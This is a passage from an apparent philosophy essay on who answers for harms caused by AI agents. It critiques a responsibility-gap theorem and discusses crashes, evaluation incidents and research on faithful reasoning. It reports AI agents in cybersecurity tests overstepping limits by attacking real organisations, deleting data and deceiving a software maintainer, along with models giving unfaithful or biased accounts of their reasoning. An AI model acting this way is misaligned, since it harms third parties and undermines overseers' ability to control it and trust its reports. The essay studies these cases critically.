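The theorem concerns feedback loops in which humans and AI agents respond to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and *n* the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop.

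Some outcomes depend only on the members of that loop, so by the first axiom nobody else can have a share in them. By a lemma, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each has to predict an AI agent whose private information they cannot see. The second axiom therefore limits each share to 1 − *a*, so the shares total at most *n*(1 − *a*). The fourth axiom requires them to total 1, which is impossible once *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold called the accountability horizon. The proof does not use the third axiom.

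In a loop of three members the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody. The paper's two worked examples with loops both fall below the threshold. A group of doctors using diagnostic and treatment software scores 0.175, and a financial trading system scores 0.621. In a computer test of 3,000 randomly generated groups, the predicted threshold appeared every time. The paper notes that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes any real system.

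The theorem does not apply to the hospital case, because the manager gave an instruction and left, so influence ran one way and there was no loop. Suppose instead that he had stayed and exchanged messages with the agent as it worked, and that the agent's two scores were 0.9 and 0.8. Then *a* would be 0.72, above the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two, and 44% of the responsibility would belong to nobody. In this model, responsibility is easier to assign if the manager goes home than if he stays to supervise, which is the opposite of what one would expect for blame.

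The axioms concern accountability, or perhaps liability to compensate, since Tibebu and Shemtaga draw partly on the law of damages. None of the axioms mentions giving reasons, and completeness would make no sense as a condition on answerability, because the developer does not owe the family less of an answer if the manager owes them a full one. The axioms also do not quite match accountability as Sparrow understands it. Because an AI agent can hold a share, an assignment could satisfy all four axioms and still place most of the responsibility on something that nobody can punish.

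It is reasonable to blame people only if they made a causal difference, but the foreseeability bound is much harder to accept. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a sleeping man foresees a one-in-six chance of killing him. If the man dies, the shooter is wholly rather than one-sixth to blame. Knowledge of a risk can make someone fully blameworthy, so the probability of a harm is the wrong measure of a person's share of responsibility for it. The example also breaks the second and fourth axioms together, and it involves no AI, which suggests that the conflict comes more from the axioms than from autonomous machines.

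Completeness assumes that every harm must have someone responsible for all of it, which a sceptic about responsibility gaps would dispute. Even Matthias thinks that society should simply bear the cost of some accidents, such as the loss of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that weakening the requirement only moves the threshold, which rises to 1 − 1/(2*n*) if the shares need to reach just one half. They also cite the legal rule of joint and several liability, but that rule counts against the assumption that shares add up to 1, since it lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss.

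The lemma also has a problem, because an agent can be independent of its supervisor and still be easy to predict. If the hospital's agent deleted the same wrong folder on 99 nights out of 100, against the manager's wishes and for reasons hidden from him, it would score very high for autonomy. The manager could still foresee the next deletion with near certainty, though the lemma implies that he could not. A related inequality in the paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is anyway, but the final bound omits it. So the theorem as it stands does not establish its threshold, even for people who accept the axioms.

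Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that above the threshold, audits and greater transparency cannot help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. That conclusion is about dividing up responsibility, so it gives no reason to doubt that an audit could help the manager, or anyone else in the loop, answer the family's questions.

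## Who gave reasons and who was sanctioned in real cases?

The people who give reasons for the harm are often not the people who are punished for it. An investigator who gets a full explanation may have no power to punish anyone, and a court may punish someone without hearing much of an explanation. This section starts with two self-driving car accidents because officials have had years to deal with them. A self-driving car counts as an AI agent because nobody approves each of its many small decisions.

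### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software went wrong.

In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, explained the crash. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

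Besides the cause of the crash, the board learned some of Uber's reasons. Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control because the braking could make the car behave erratically, and that it relied on the safety driver to intervene. This is a justifying reason, but a weak one, because Uber had not designed the software to alert the driver when hard braking was needed. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

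The board named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. The board could demand answers from Uber, but it does not decide who is to blame and could not punish Uber for what those answers revealed. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

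Prosecutors had the power to punish, and they treated the company and the driver differently. In March 2019, a county attorney announced in a short letter, without explaining why, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television talent show, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and was checking work messages on another phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, so no trial jury assessed her explanation, and she received three years of supervised probation.

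Uber still faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test within days of the crash, and the company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum later that month. But the suspension came before anyone had established fault, so it was at least partly a precaution, and the settlement did not require Uber to accept blame.

It was fair to blame Vasquez if she was looking at her phone, since she could easily have avoided the crash and knew that her job was to watch the road. Uber had a better opportunity to prevent it. The company could have kept a second person in the car, added an alert or checked footage from its driver-facing cameras more often. There may be good legal reasons for not prosecuting a company, because a prosecutor has to fit the decisions of many employees into the definition of a crime, but those reasons don't make the company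 less blameworthy. The Tempe case therefore gives little support to the idea of an accountability gap, since at least two parties could fairly be blamed, although only Vasquez was prosecuted.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and fled. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. When Cruise recalled its cars the next month, it explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic.

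Cruise was slower to tell regulators about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to let a video show what happened, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator.

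Cruise received three penalties in 2024, all for what it had failed to report. The federal regulator fined the company $1.5 million, California's utilities commission collected $112,500, and federal prosecutors imposed a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. The state's motor vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023. It judged the cars unsafe and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, which Cruise disputed, so only part of that sanction was for a failure to answer. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs. The settlement with the injured woman was between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports, or about four to six times the three penalties together.

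Penalties of this kind avoid the problem of control that Matthias and Sparrow raised. Even if nobody at Cruise could have foreseen what the car would do, the people who wrote the reports knew what it had done and could easily have said so. A regulator can therefore fairly sanction a company for hiding the truth about a harm without first showing that the company was at fault for the harm. In Duff's terms, the company owed an answer, and withholding part of it was a separate wrong.

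Blame for the dragging is harder to assign. Exponent, an engineering firm that took part in the review, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. If the engineers should have foreseen that a person might be under the car, Cruise was at fault for the dragging too, and no fine addressed it. Nobody at Cruise was to blame for that part of her injuries if the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen this, even if many people could explain how it happened. The driver who hit her first had the most to answer for, but drove away and gave no reasons.

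### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar cases, which it described nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agents were asked to find secret information hidden on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

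Nobody was directing these agents. In September, Anthropic published a longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth case and puts each run at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One agent downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of its records. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and used it to get into a security company's database. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

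Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three cases the next day and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. By September it had notified everyone affected. People cannot demand reasons for a harm they do not know about. The family in the hospital case at least knows that someone has died, but the victims in these cases depended on the company that owed them an answer to tell them what had happened.

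Anthropic gave a fairly full account of its own part. It conceded that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the tests as they ran. It also wrote that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone," in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture." In a blameless postmortem, staff describe what went wrong without fear of discipline, on the theory that this makes them more candid. The practice deliberately separates explaining what happened from being punished for it, much as the transport safety board does.

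An employer is entitled to make that bargain with its own staff, but not on behalf of the companies whose systems its agents entered. Those companies remain free to blame Anthropic. The "as if" also matters, because a company can take charge of the fixes, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, without admitting that the harm was its fault. The July post names no employee and mentions no penalty. TechSpot reported that Anthropic later went further and called the incidents a "failure of operational security".

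Anthropic also withdrew part of its first answer. In July, it had said that the agents attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements, and concluded that the agents had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. An outside investigator is useful here because Anthropic holds the evidence and has an interest in how people interpret it. Even so, Anthropic itself corrected its earlier, more flattering explanation.

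On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code.

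The institute stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its account in early August, it notified GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the users the agents had approached. AISI reports that it found no resulting real-world harm. There was still something to answer for, because the maintainer had to deal with a stranger's deception, and the code might have done damage if the maintainer had been less careful.

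Anthropic had not known that its agents could reach the internet, but AISI had connected its agents on purpose and so had a decision to defend. AISI said it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. This is close to an ideal answer in Duff's sense, because AISI gave a reason for its decision and admitted where that reason stopped being good enough. The report mentions no sanctions.

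Anthropic, which had trained the model but not run the test, initially said less. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, but gave no reasons for anyone's actions. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess the model's conduct in the institute's test as well, and in October AISI published a further report on why Mythos 5 had tried to get the harmful code accepted.

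### Who has asked for more, and who might be punished

European Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, according to Foo's report for Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The requests were part of a wider exercise in which more than 30 AI companies received questions about safety, security and training, MLex reported.

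By early December, the Commission had still not punished anyone. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the EU's AI Act, a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. So far the Commission has followed Duff's order, in which answering comes before liability.

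The Act may not allow a fine for the incidents, because it exempts research. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, while some legal experts doubt that the law reaches that far. If those experts are right, the companies will have escaped a fine through a gap in the law's coverage, which legislators created by choosing to exempt research. That would not show that a fine would be unfair, since both companies had chances to secure their tests and Anthropic has said what it could have done better.

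A public interest law group, rather than Hugging Face, has also sued OpenAI in California (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint accuses the company of breaking the state's computer crime law and relies on a new rule that bars defendants from pleading that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order would protect other people without necessarily punishing OpenAI for what happened to Hugging Face.

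### The school in Minab

The worst of these cases may not involve an autonomous machine. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

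The role of AI is still disputed. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

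If a person did decide, someone in the chain of command can presumably say what they took the building to be and why. The parents have no official answer because the Pentagon has not published one, and it could just as easily withhold its findings after a strike that involved no AI. So far, this looks like the Pentagon withholding an answer, not an answerability gap.

That inference would be safer if the human decision had been careful. Over a thousand targets in a day is more than one every 90 seconds. Many people were presumably working in parallel, so the figure is little evidence of how long anyone spent on the school, but the pace suggests how an officer might approve a target without any reason of their own to think it military. Such an officer could say only that the list had usually been right. The doctor who trusts a diagnostic system is in the same position, except that here the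 question is whether anyone checked how old the information was. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding good reasons or bad ones, or has found that nobody had any.

An older case shows that officials can also explain a wrongful killing without punishing anyone when humans are in control throughout. In August 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after mistaking an aid worker for a bomber. The Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks. An air force general then reviewed the strike, attributed it to errors of interpretation and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. The Pentagon disciplined no one. People disagree about whether this was a fair response to honest errors or a failure to punish carelessness, and the same disagreement would arise if software had misidentified the aid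 worker.

### Which gaps the cases contain

The table of hospital deaths covered whether anyone was a *fair* target of sanction. The real cases show that this is a separate question from whether anyone was actually sanctioned.

| Case | Can anyone give the reasons? | Is anyone a fair target? | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tempe** | Yes. Uber gave many of them to investigators. | Yes, the driver and Uber | Probation for the driver; Uber lost permission to test in Arizona |
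| **Cruise** | Yes, though the company at first left out part of the story. | Yes for the reports; arguable for the dragging | About $2.1 million in penalties for the reports; suspended permits |
| **Anthropic's tests** | Yes, for the company's own conduct | Probably Anthropic, and perhaps Irregular | No EU fine by early December 2026 |
| **AISI's test** | Yes | Arguable, and there was no resulting harm | None mentioned in its report |
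| **Minab** | Probably, if a person decided | Unknown while the findings are unpublished | Unknown |

In the Tempe case, someone can give the reasons and someone can fairly be blamed, so there is no gap. The same is probably true of Anthropic's tests and of Cruise's conduct towards its regulators. The dragging in San Francisco is the best candidate for an accountability gap, where the reasons are available but nobody can fairly be blamed. It qualifies only if Cruise's engineers could not have been expected to foresee it. No case here is clearly one where nobody can give the reasons, though Minab might turn out to be. If it does, the cause could be a hurried human procedure as easily as a machine.

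These placements depend on asking about the people rather than the agent. Anthropic can say why it ran its tests as it did, but when it investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it could not identify a single root cause. The record contains much less about why the agent itself continued.

The sample is also biased towards cases that someone could explain, because each came to light through an investigation or a disclosure. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into did not know about it until the company called. A harm that nobody can explain may never be listed here, because nobody would know that an AI agent had caused it.

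## Can an AI agent give the reasons itself?

The morning after the patient's death, the hospital's IT manager could ask the agent why it deleted the records, and a current agent would reply within seconds. Suppose it writes that the two sets of files had matching names and similar sizes, so it took one set for duplicates, and that removing duplicates seemed the safest way to free the space the manager wanted. It adds that it should have compared the dates and that it is sorry. The Pentagon has told the parents in Minab less than that. But an accident investigator can explain a death without answering for it, so the family still has to ask whether the agent is answering for this death or only explaining it.

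### What answering takes

The manager can certainly answer. Suppose he tells the family that he left the agent running overnight because the servers were close to full. This is an answer only if it is a reason that justifies his decision. "I was exhausted" might explain the same decision, but it doesn't offer a justification.

The reason also has to be the one he acted on. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. If the manager didn't learn that the servers were full until the next day, he is offering the family a rationalisation, even though full servers would have been a fair reason.

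Answering for a decision also requires owning the decision and the reasons for it. A press officer who reads out the manager's statement tells the family his reasons, but she does not answer for the decision, because neither was hers. The manager presents the reasons as his own, and it reflects badly on him if they turn out to be false or weak.

He also has to be ready to respond to objections, because a letter he refused to discuss would be a partial answer at best. A relative might reply that he could have bought another disk that afternoon. He can rebut the objection or accept it, and if he accepts it, he should run the servers differently from then on.

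These are requirements for giving an answer, and as Hubbs argued, a person can owe an answer without having one to give. But if an AI agent owes a family reasons and cannot give them, the family still does not get the reasons it wants.

### Whether the agent had any reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make the most detailed case for having machines give reasons. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who chooses between job applicants with the help of software that ranks them. Herbert thinks an applicant named April belongs in the top three, but the software leaves her out. Its ranking may reflect something he missed, or it may be biased against Black women. Unless he knows why the software ranked her as it did, he cannot tell which, and his decision will be arbitrary.

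Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert needs the software's motivating reasons. Philosophers distinguish these from normative reasons, which are facts that actually favour an action. "Motivating reason" is another name for a justifying reason, and such a reason can be false, as when a person eats spinach for its iron although spinach is a poor source of it. Baum and colleagues keep the idea that a motivating reason favours the action from the agent's point of view, but they don't take this to imply awareness. On their functional view, a piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays the right part in determining what the system does. The hospital's agent would then have had a reason for deleting the files, namely that they were duplicates, even though they weren't.

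On this view, the family can also ask better questions. Baum and colleagues separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about how the facts should count. In one example, Herbert and the software both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software ignores the degree and counts the bribe against April. Herbert, a man of low character, counts it in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. The hospital's agent might never have read the dates on the records, like a careless clerk, or it might have read them and given them no weight against the disk space, like a callous one. If an engineer says only that the file names matched, the family still can't tell which happened.

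Baum and colleagues insist that an explanation should cite the information that actually contributed to the output, not confabulations, which are sincere but invented accounts. That information can be hard to identify because, as they concede, the workings of a neural network may be hidden or too complicated for anyone to follow. They propose building a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar inputs and using it to identify the reasons. An existing method called LIME works in a similar way. It can show, for example, that a program labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture.

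But two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose every file the agent deleted had a matching name and also sat in a folder called "old". A simple model that used only the folder would predict the deletions just as well as one that used only the names. Until someone moves the files and runs the agent again, the claim that it deleted them because their names matched is a guess, and Baum and colleagues' own rule against confabulation should exclude it.

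Other philosophers dispute whether AI models have reasons to be found. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that explainable AI methods reveal a model's reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, hold that it can be appropriate to speak of a system's own reasons. They start from the fact that people rely on AI for its good results. This starting point makes sense for a system that is consistently right, since it must be responding to something relevant, but it helps less when a system fails, which is when people ask for reasons.

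Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, would ask the machine itself for its reasons. In his main example, a robot called NAO leads a discussion in a nursing home and reveals what a resident, Tom, told it in confidence. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from NAO because its action affected his interests, just as he could from a fellow resident who did the same. NAO's programmed priorities and learned patterns guide what it does, so they can serve as its reasons in a technical sense. NAO's lack of intent does not rule out Tom's demand. If a robot bumps into a nurse and makes him spill hot coffee on a patient, the patient can ask the nurse to explain himself even though he did not mean to do it.

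Kropf accepts too little as an answer. He suggests that NAO could answer a justified demand by displaying the words "I didn't mean to make you angry." The sentence is true of NAO, but it would be equally true of anything without intentions, such as a burst pipe. It gives Tom no reason in favour of repeating his secrets. Kropf acknowledges that his account can look circular, because he calls a robot answerable when people are justified in demanding an explanation from it. He replies that the practice of asking and answering is part of what makes people answerable. That is plausible for people, who usually have reasons to give when someone asks, but it does not follow that a machine acquires reasons because residents start asking it for them.

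### Doing wrong without being responsible

*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) distinguishes two types of moral agent, which helps identify what the hospital's agent may lack. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, and a responsible moral agent can also be accountable for doing so. Acting wrongly requires the capacity for intentional action and some moral concepts. Accountability also requires responsiveness to moral reasons and an understanding of why they matter. A child who punches a classmate has done something wrong, though she is not yet accountable for it as an adult would be. If a giraffe put in charge of a bank's security somehow empties the bank, the giraffe has done nothing wrong, but the person who gave it that role has.

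Semler allows, in a footnote, that weaker kinds of responsibility, such as answerability, might apply to an agent of the child's type. Such a machine could do wrong and explain why without being open to blame. Shoemaker's theory would classify it in roughly this way, but Smith's theory does not allow that combination.

Semler grouped the AI systems of January 2025 with the giraffe because they had neither mental states nor moral concepts, arguing partly that crediting them with beliefs and intentions did not help explain what they did. This is harder to maintain about an agent that spends a night working out how to free disk space. "It believed the files were duplicates" is the shortest good explanation of the deletion, and an engineer who refused to use it would have trouble predicting what the agent would delete next. The distinction does not depend on how those systems are classified,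 and it comes with a usable test. One way to tell whether an agent is responsive to a reason is to ask whether it would have acted differently if the reason had been different, which researchers can try with a machine.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's stated reasoning is faithful when it describes what actually produced the output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic researchers in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that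 left the hint out was longer on average, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity.

The same researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to give that answer more than 99% of the time. In most of the settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time and often made an elaborate case for the wrong answer instead.

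A model can easily use a hint of this kind without writing anything down. The evaluation group METR repeated the exercise that August with clues that were hard to decipher, and found that the models almost always wrote out their reasoning. An agent that plans for hours also has to put much of its planning into words to carry it out. Its notes from the night of the deletion are therefore better evidence than an account it writes the next morning, though they might still omit a simple influence such as a folder's name.

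In another Anthropic study, from October 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether models have any access to their own inner states. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, added it to a model while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

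Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model would accept a reply as its own. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he repeated the test but also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for having thought of it. The model's answer therefore depended on some trace of what it had been about to say, not only on the transcript. But a false trace was enough to make it claim an act that was not its own and explain why it had done it.

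These models are now several generations old. A more recent and more serious case is the July 2026 test at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. The agent's stated reason for targeting people outside the exercise was often that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test inside a simulation and ran it again. They studied what the model did and wrote while working, and also asked it directly what the exercise permitted.

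Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated, and the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model the target was a real person who was not part of the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

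The replay is close to Semler's test. If the belief that nobody real would suffer had allowed the attacks, removing it should have prevented some of them. A man who fires a pistol he thinks is a toy has an excuse, but a poor one if he would still have fired had he known it was real. Semler describes psychopaths similarly, as people who may know which acts are wrong but do not treat that as a reason to refrain.

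One possible defence of the model is that it may not have believed the researchers when they said the target was real, since a test could easily include that statement falsely. In that case the experiment never removed its belief that the target was not real. But then the model's separate admission that an attack would harm real people is weak evidence of what it believed while attacking. An investigator who had only the model's own words would have two incompatible accounts and no way to choose between them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

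Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also more often stated that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would appear outside a test. Anthropic independently found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models, and suspects that changes in training caused this. Its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. If the hospital's developer had relied on similar checks, it could have trusted its agent's explanations in good faith.

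### Whether the agent can stand behind what it says

Even a perfectly faithful report of an AI agent's reasons might not be an answer. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues for this, starting from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim is an action by which speakers commit themselves to defending it and accepting what follows from it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, and so hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to.

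1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and what they produce is not testimony.
4. So a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if some person takes responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady compare AI to a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, much as one reads a thermometer. The listener draws that conclusion and has to defend it, and nobody can blame the parrot for a mistake. On this view, the agent's message about matching file names is an instrument reading. If an engineer passes it on to the family as the truth, she vouches for it. If it proves false, "the machine said so" might excuse her, but it will not justify her.

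Sparrow and Flenady's argument depends mostly on the claim that machines cannot be responsible, for which they rely on wide agreement. Their own reason for it is that nobody could tell whether a machine felt remorse or suffered under punishment. That is a reason to deny accountability, but it is less obvious that standing behind a claim requires as much. They list criticism, exclusion from later discussions and punishment as consequences of careless assertion. People can criticise an AI agent or stop consulting it, but they cannot easily make this matter to the agent. Their argument will therefore persuade those who think a commitment is empty unless the speaker has something to lose, but not those who think consistency is enough.

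Another part of their case is out of date. They observe that ChatGPT can connect the word "red" with other words but cannot stop when a light turns red. Today's agents do act on their conclusions, so people can compare what they say with what they do. The comparison doesn't always favor the agents. A model that says an attack would harm real people, and then carries it out, looks much like Brandom's two-year-old. It also looks like a smoker who sincerely warns her children about cigarettes. But the smoker can feel the force of being reproached for ignoring her own warning, and that may one day get her to stop.

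It is also unclear what "I" refers to when the hospital's agent explains the deletion, because the run that deleted the records has ended. If the manager reloads the complete transcript into the same model, the model will recompute much of the internal activity that accompanied the original steps, and may have the kind of trace that Lindsey found. But agents that work for hours usually condense their earlier steps into summaries, and a model given only a summary has no more information about the deletion than any other reader. Another company's model could produce an equally convincing account from the same summary. If the hospital tried this and the two accounts matched, the agent's own account would probably be a reconstruction.

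A language-model agent at first looks most like a person in its readiness to revise. If a relative points out that the dates differed, the agent will agree at once and say what it should have done. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* draws a stricter standard from Brandom, under which speakers who contradict themselves lose their entitlement to a claim and are bound by how they repair or withdraw it. The agent's concession binds it very little, because the next run will start without that concession and may delete the same kind of file unless somebody saves it to the agent's memory, changes the agent's instructions or retrains the model. Agreeing too readily is also a fault. If the agent would also have conceded to a relative who was wrong about the dates, it did not concede because of the evidence.

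Kropf accepts a milder version of this conclusion. He thinks a good answer has to be sincere, and that a robot can be sincere only in a minimal sense, when its output reliably reflects the processes that guide its actions. He adds that technical limits and ethical design rule out deliberate deception. That may be true of a care robot with a fixed list of priorities, but it isn't a safe assumption about an agent built on a language model. One such agent created fake accounts in July 2026 to pressure a software maintainer.

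### People invent reasons too

This may seem to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a common argument that people also report their own reasoning and beliefs unreliably, so an AI's unreliable reports are not grounds for denying that it has reasoning or beliefs.

There is fairly good evidence that people sometimes explain their choices and judgments with reasons that did not produce them. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on quality. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.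 Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues later asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Many said it was wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both, they dropped those reasons but still said it was wrong.

So the fact that its account might be wrong is not enough to disqualify the hospital's agent. But if people can answer for their actions despite being poor observers of their own minds, then accurate self-observation is not what makes them able to answer. A shopper who learns about the effect of position can admit that it probably influenced her, feel a little foolish, and look at the stockings in a different order next time. The choice was hers throughout, and more accurate reports would not, on their own, make the deletion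 the agent's in the same way.

Invented reasons are also more likely to be right when they come from a person than from an AI agent. Nisbett and Wilson found that observers tended to explain people's behaviour in the same way as the people themselves did, and concluded that both were drawing on common theories about why people act. These theories are often correct about people, but a language model learns them from human writing and applies them to itself. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. The hospital's agent may likewise be giving a conscientious technician's reason when it writes that removing duplicates seemed the safest option.

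In one respect, though, the agent is easier to check than the manager. Engineers can come close to rerunning the same evening a hundred times, with the servers a little emptier each time, to see when the agent would have stayed to watch, which is impossible with a person.

### Asking the agent as a witness

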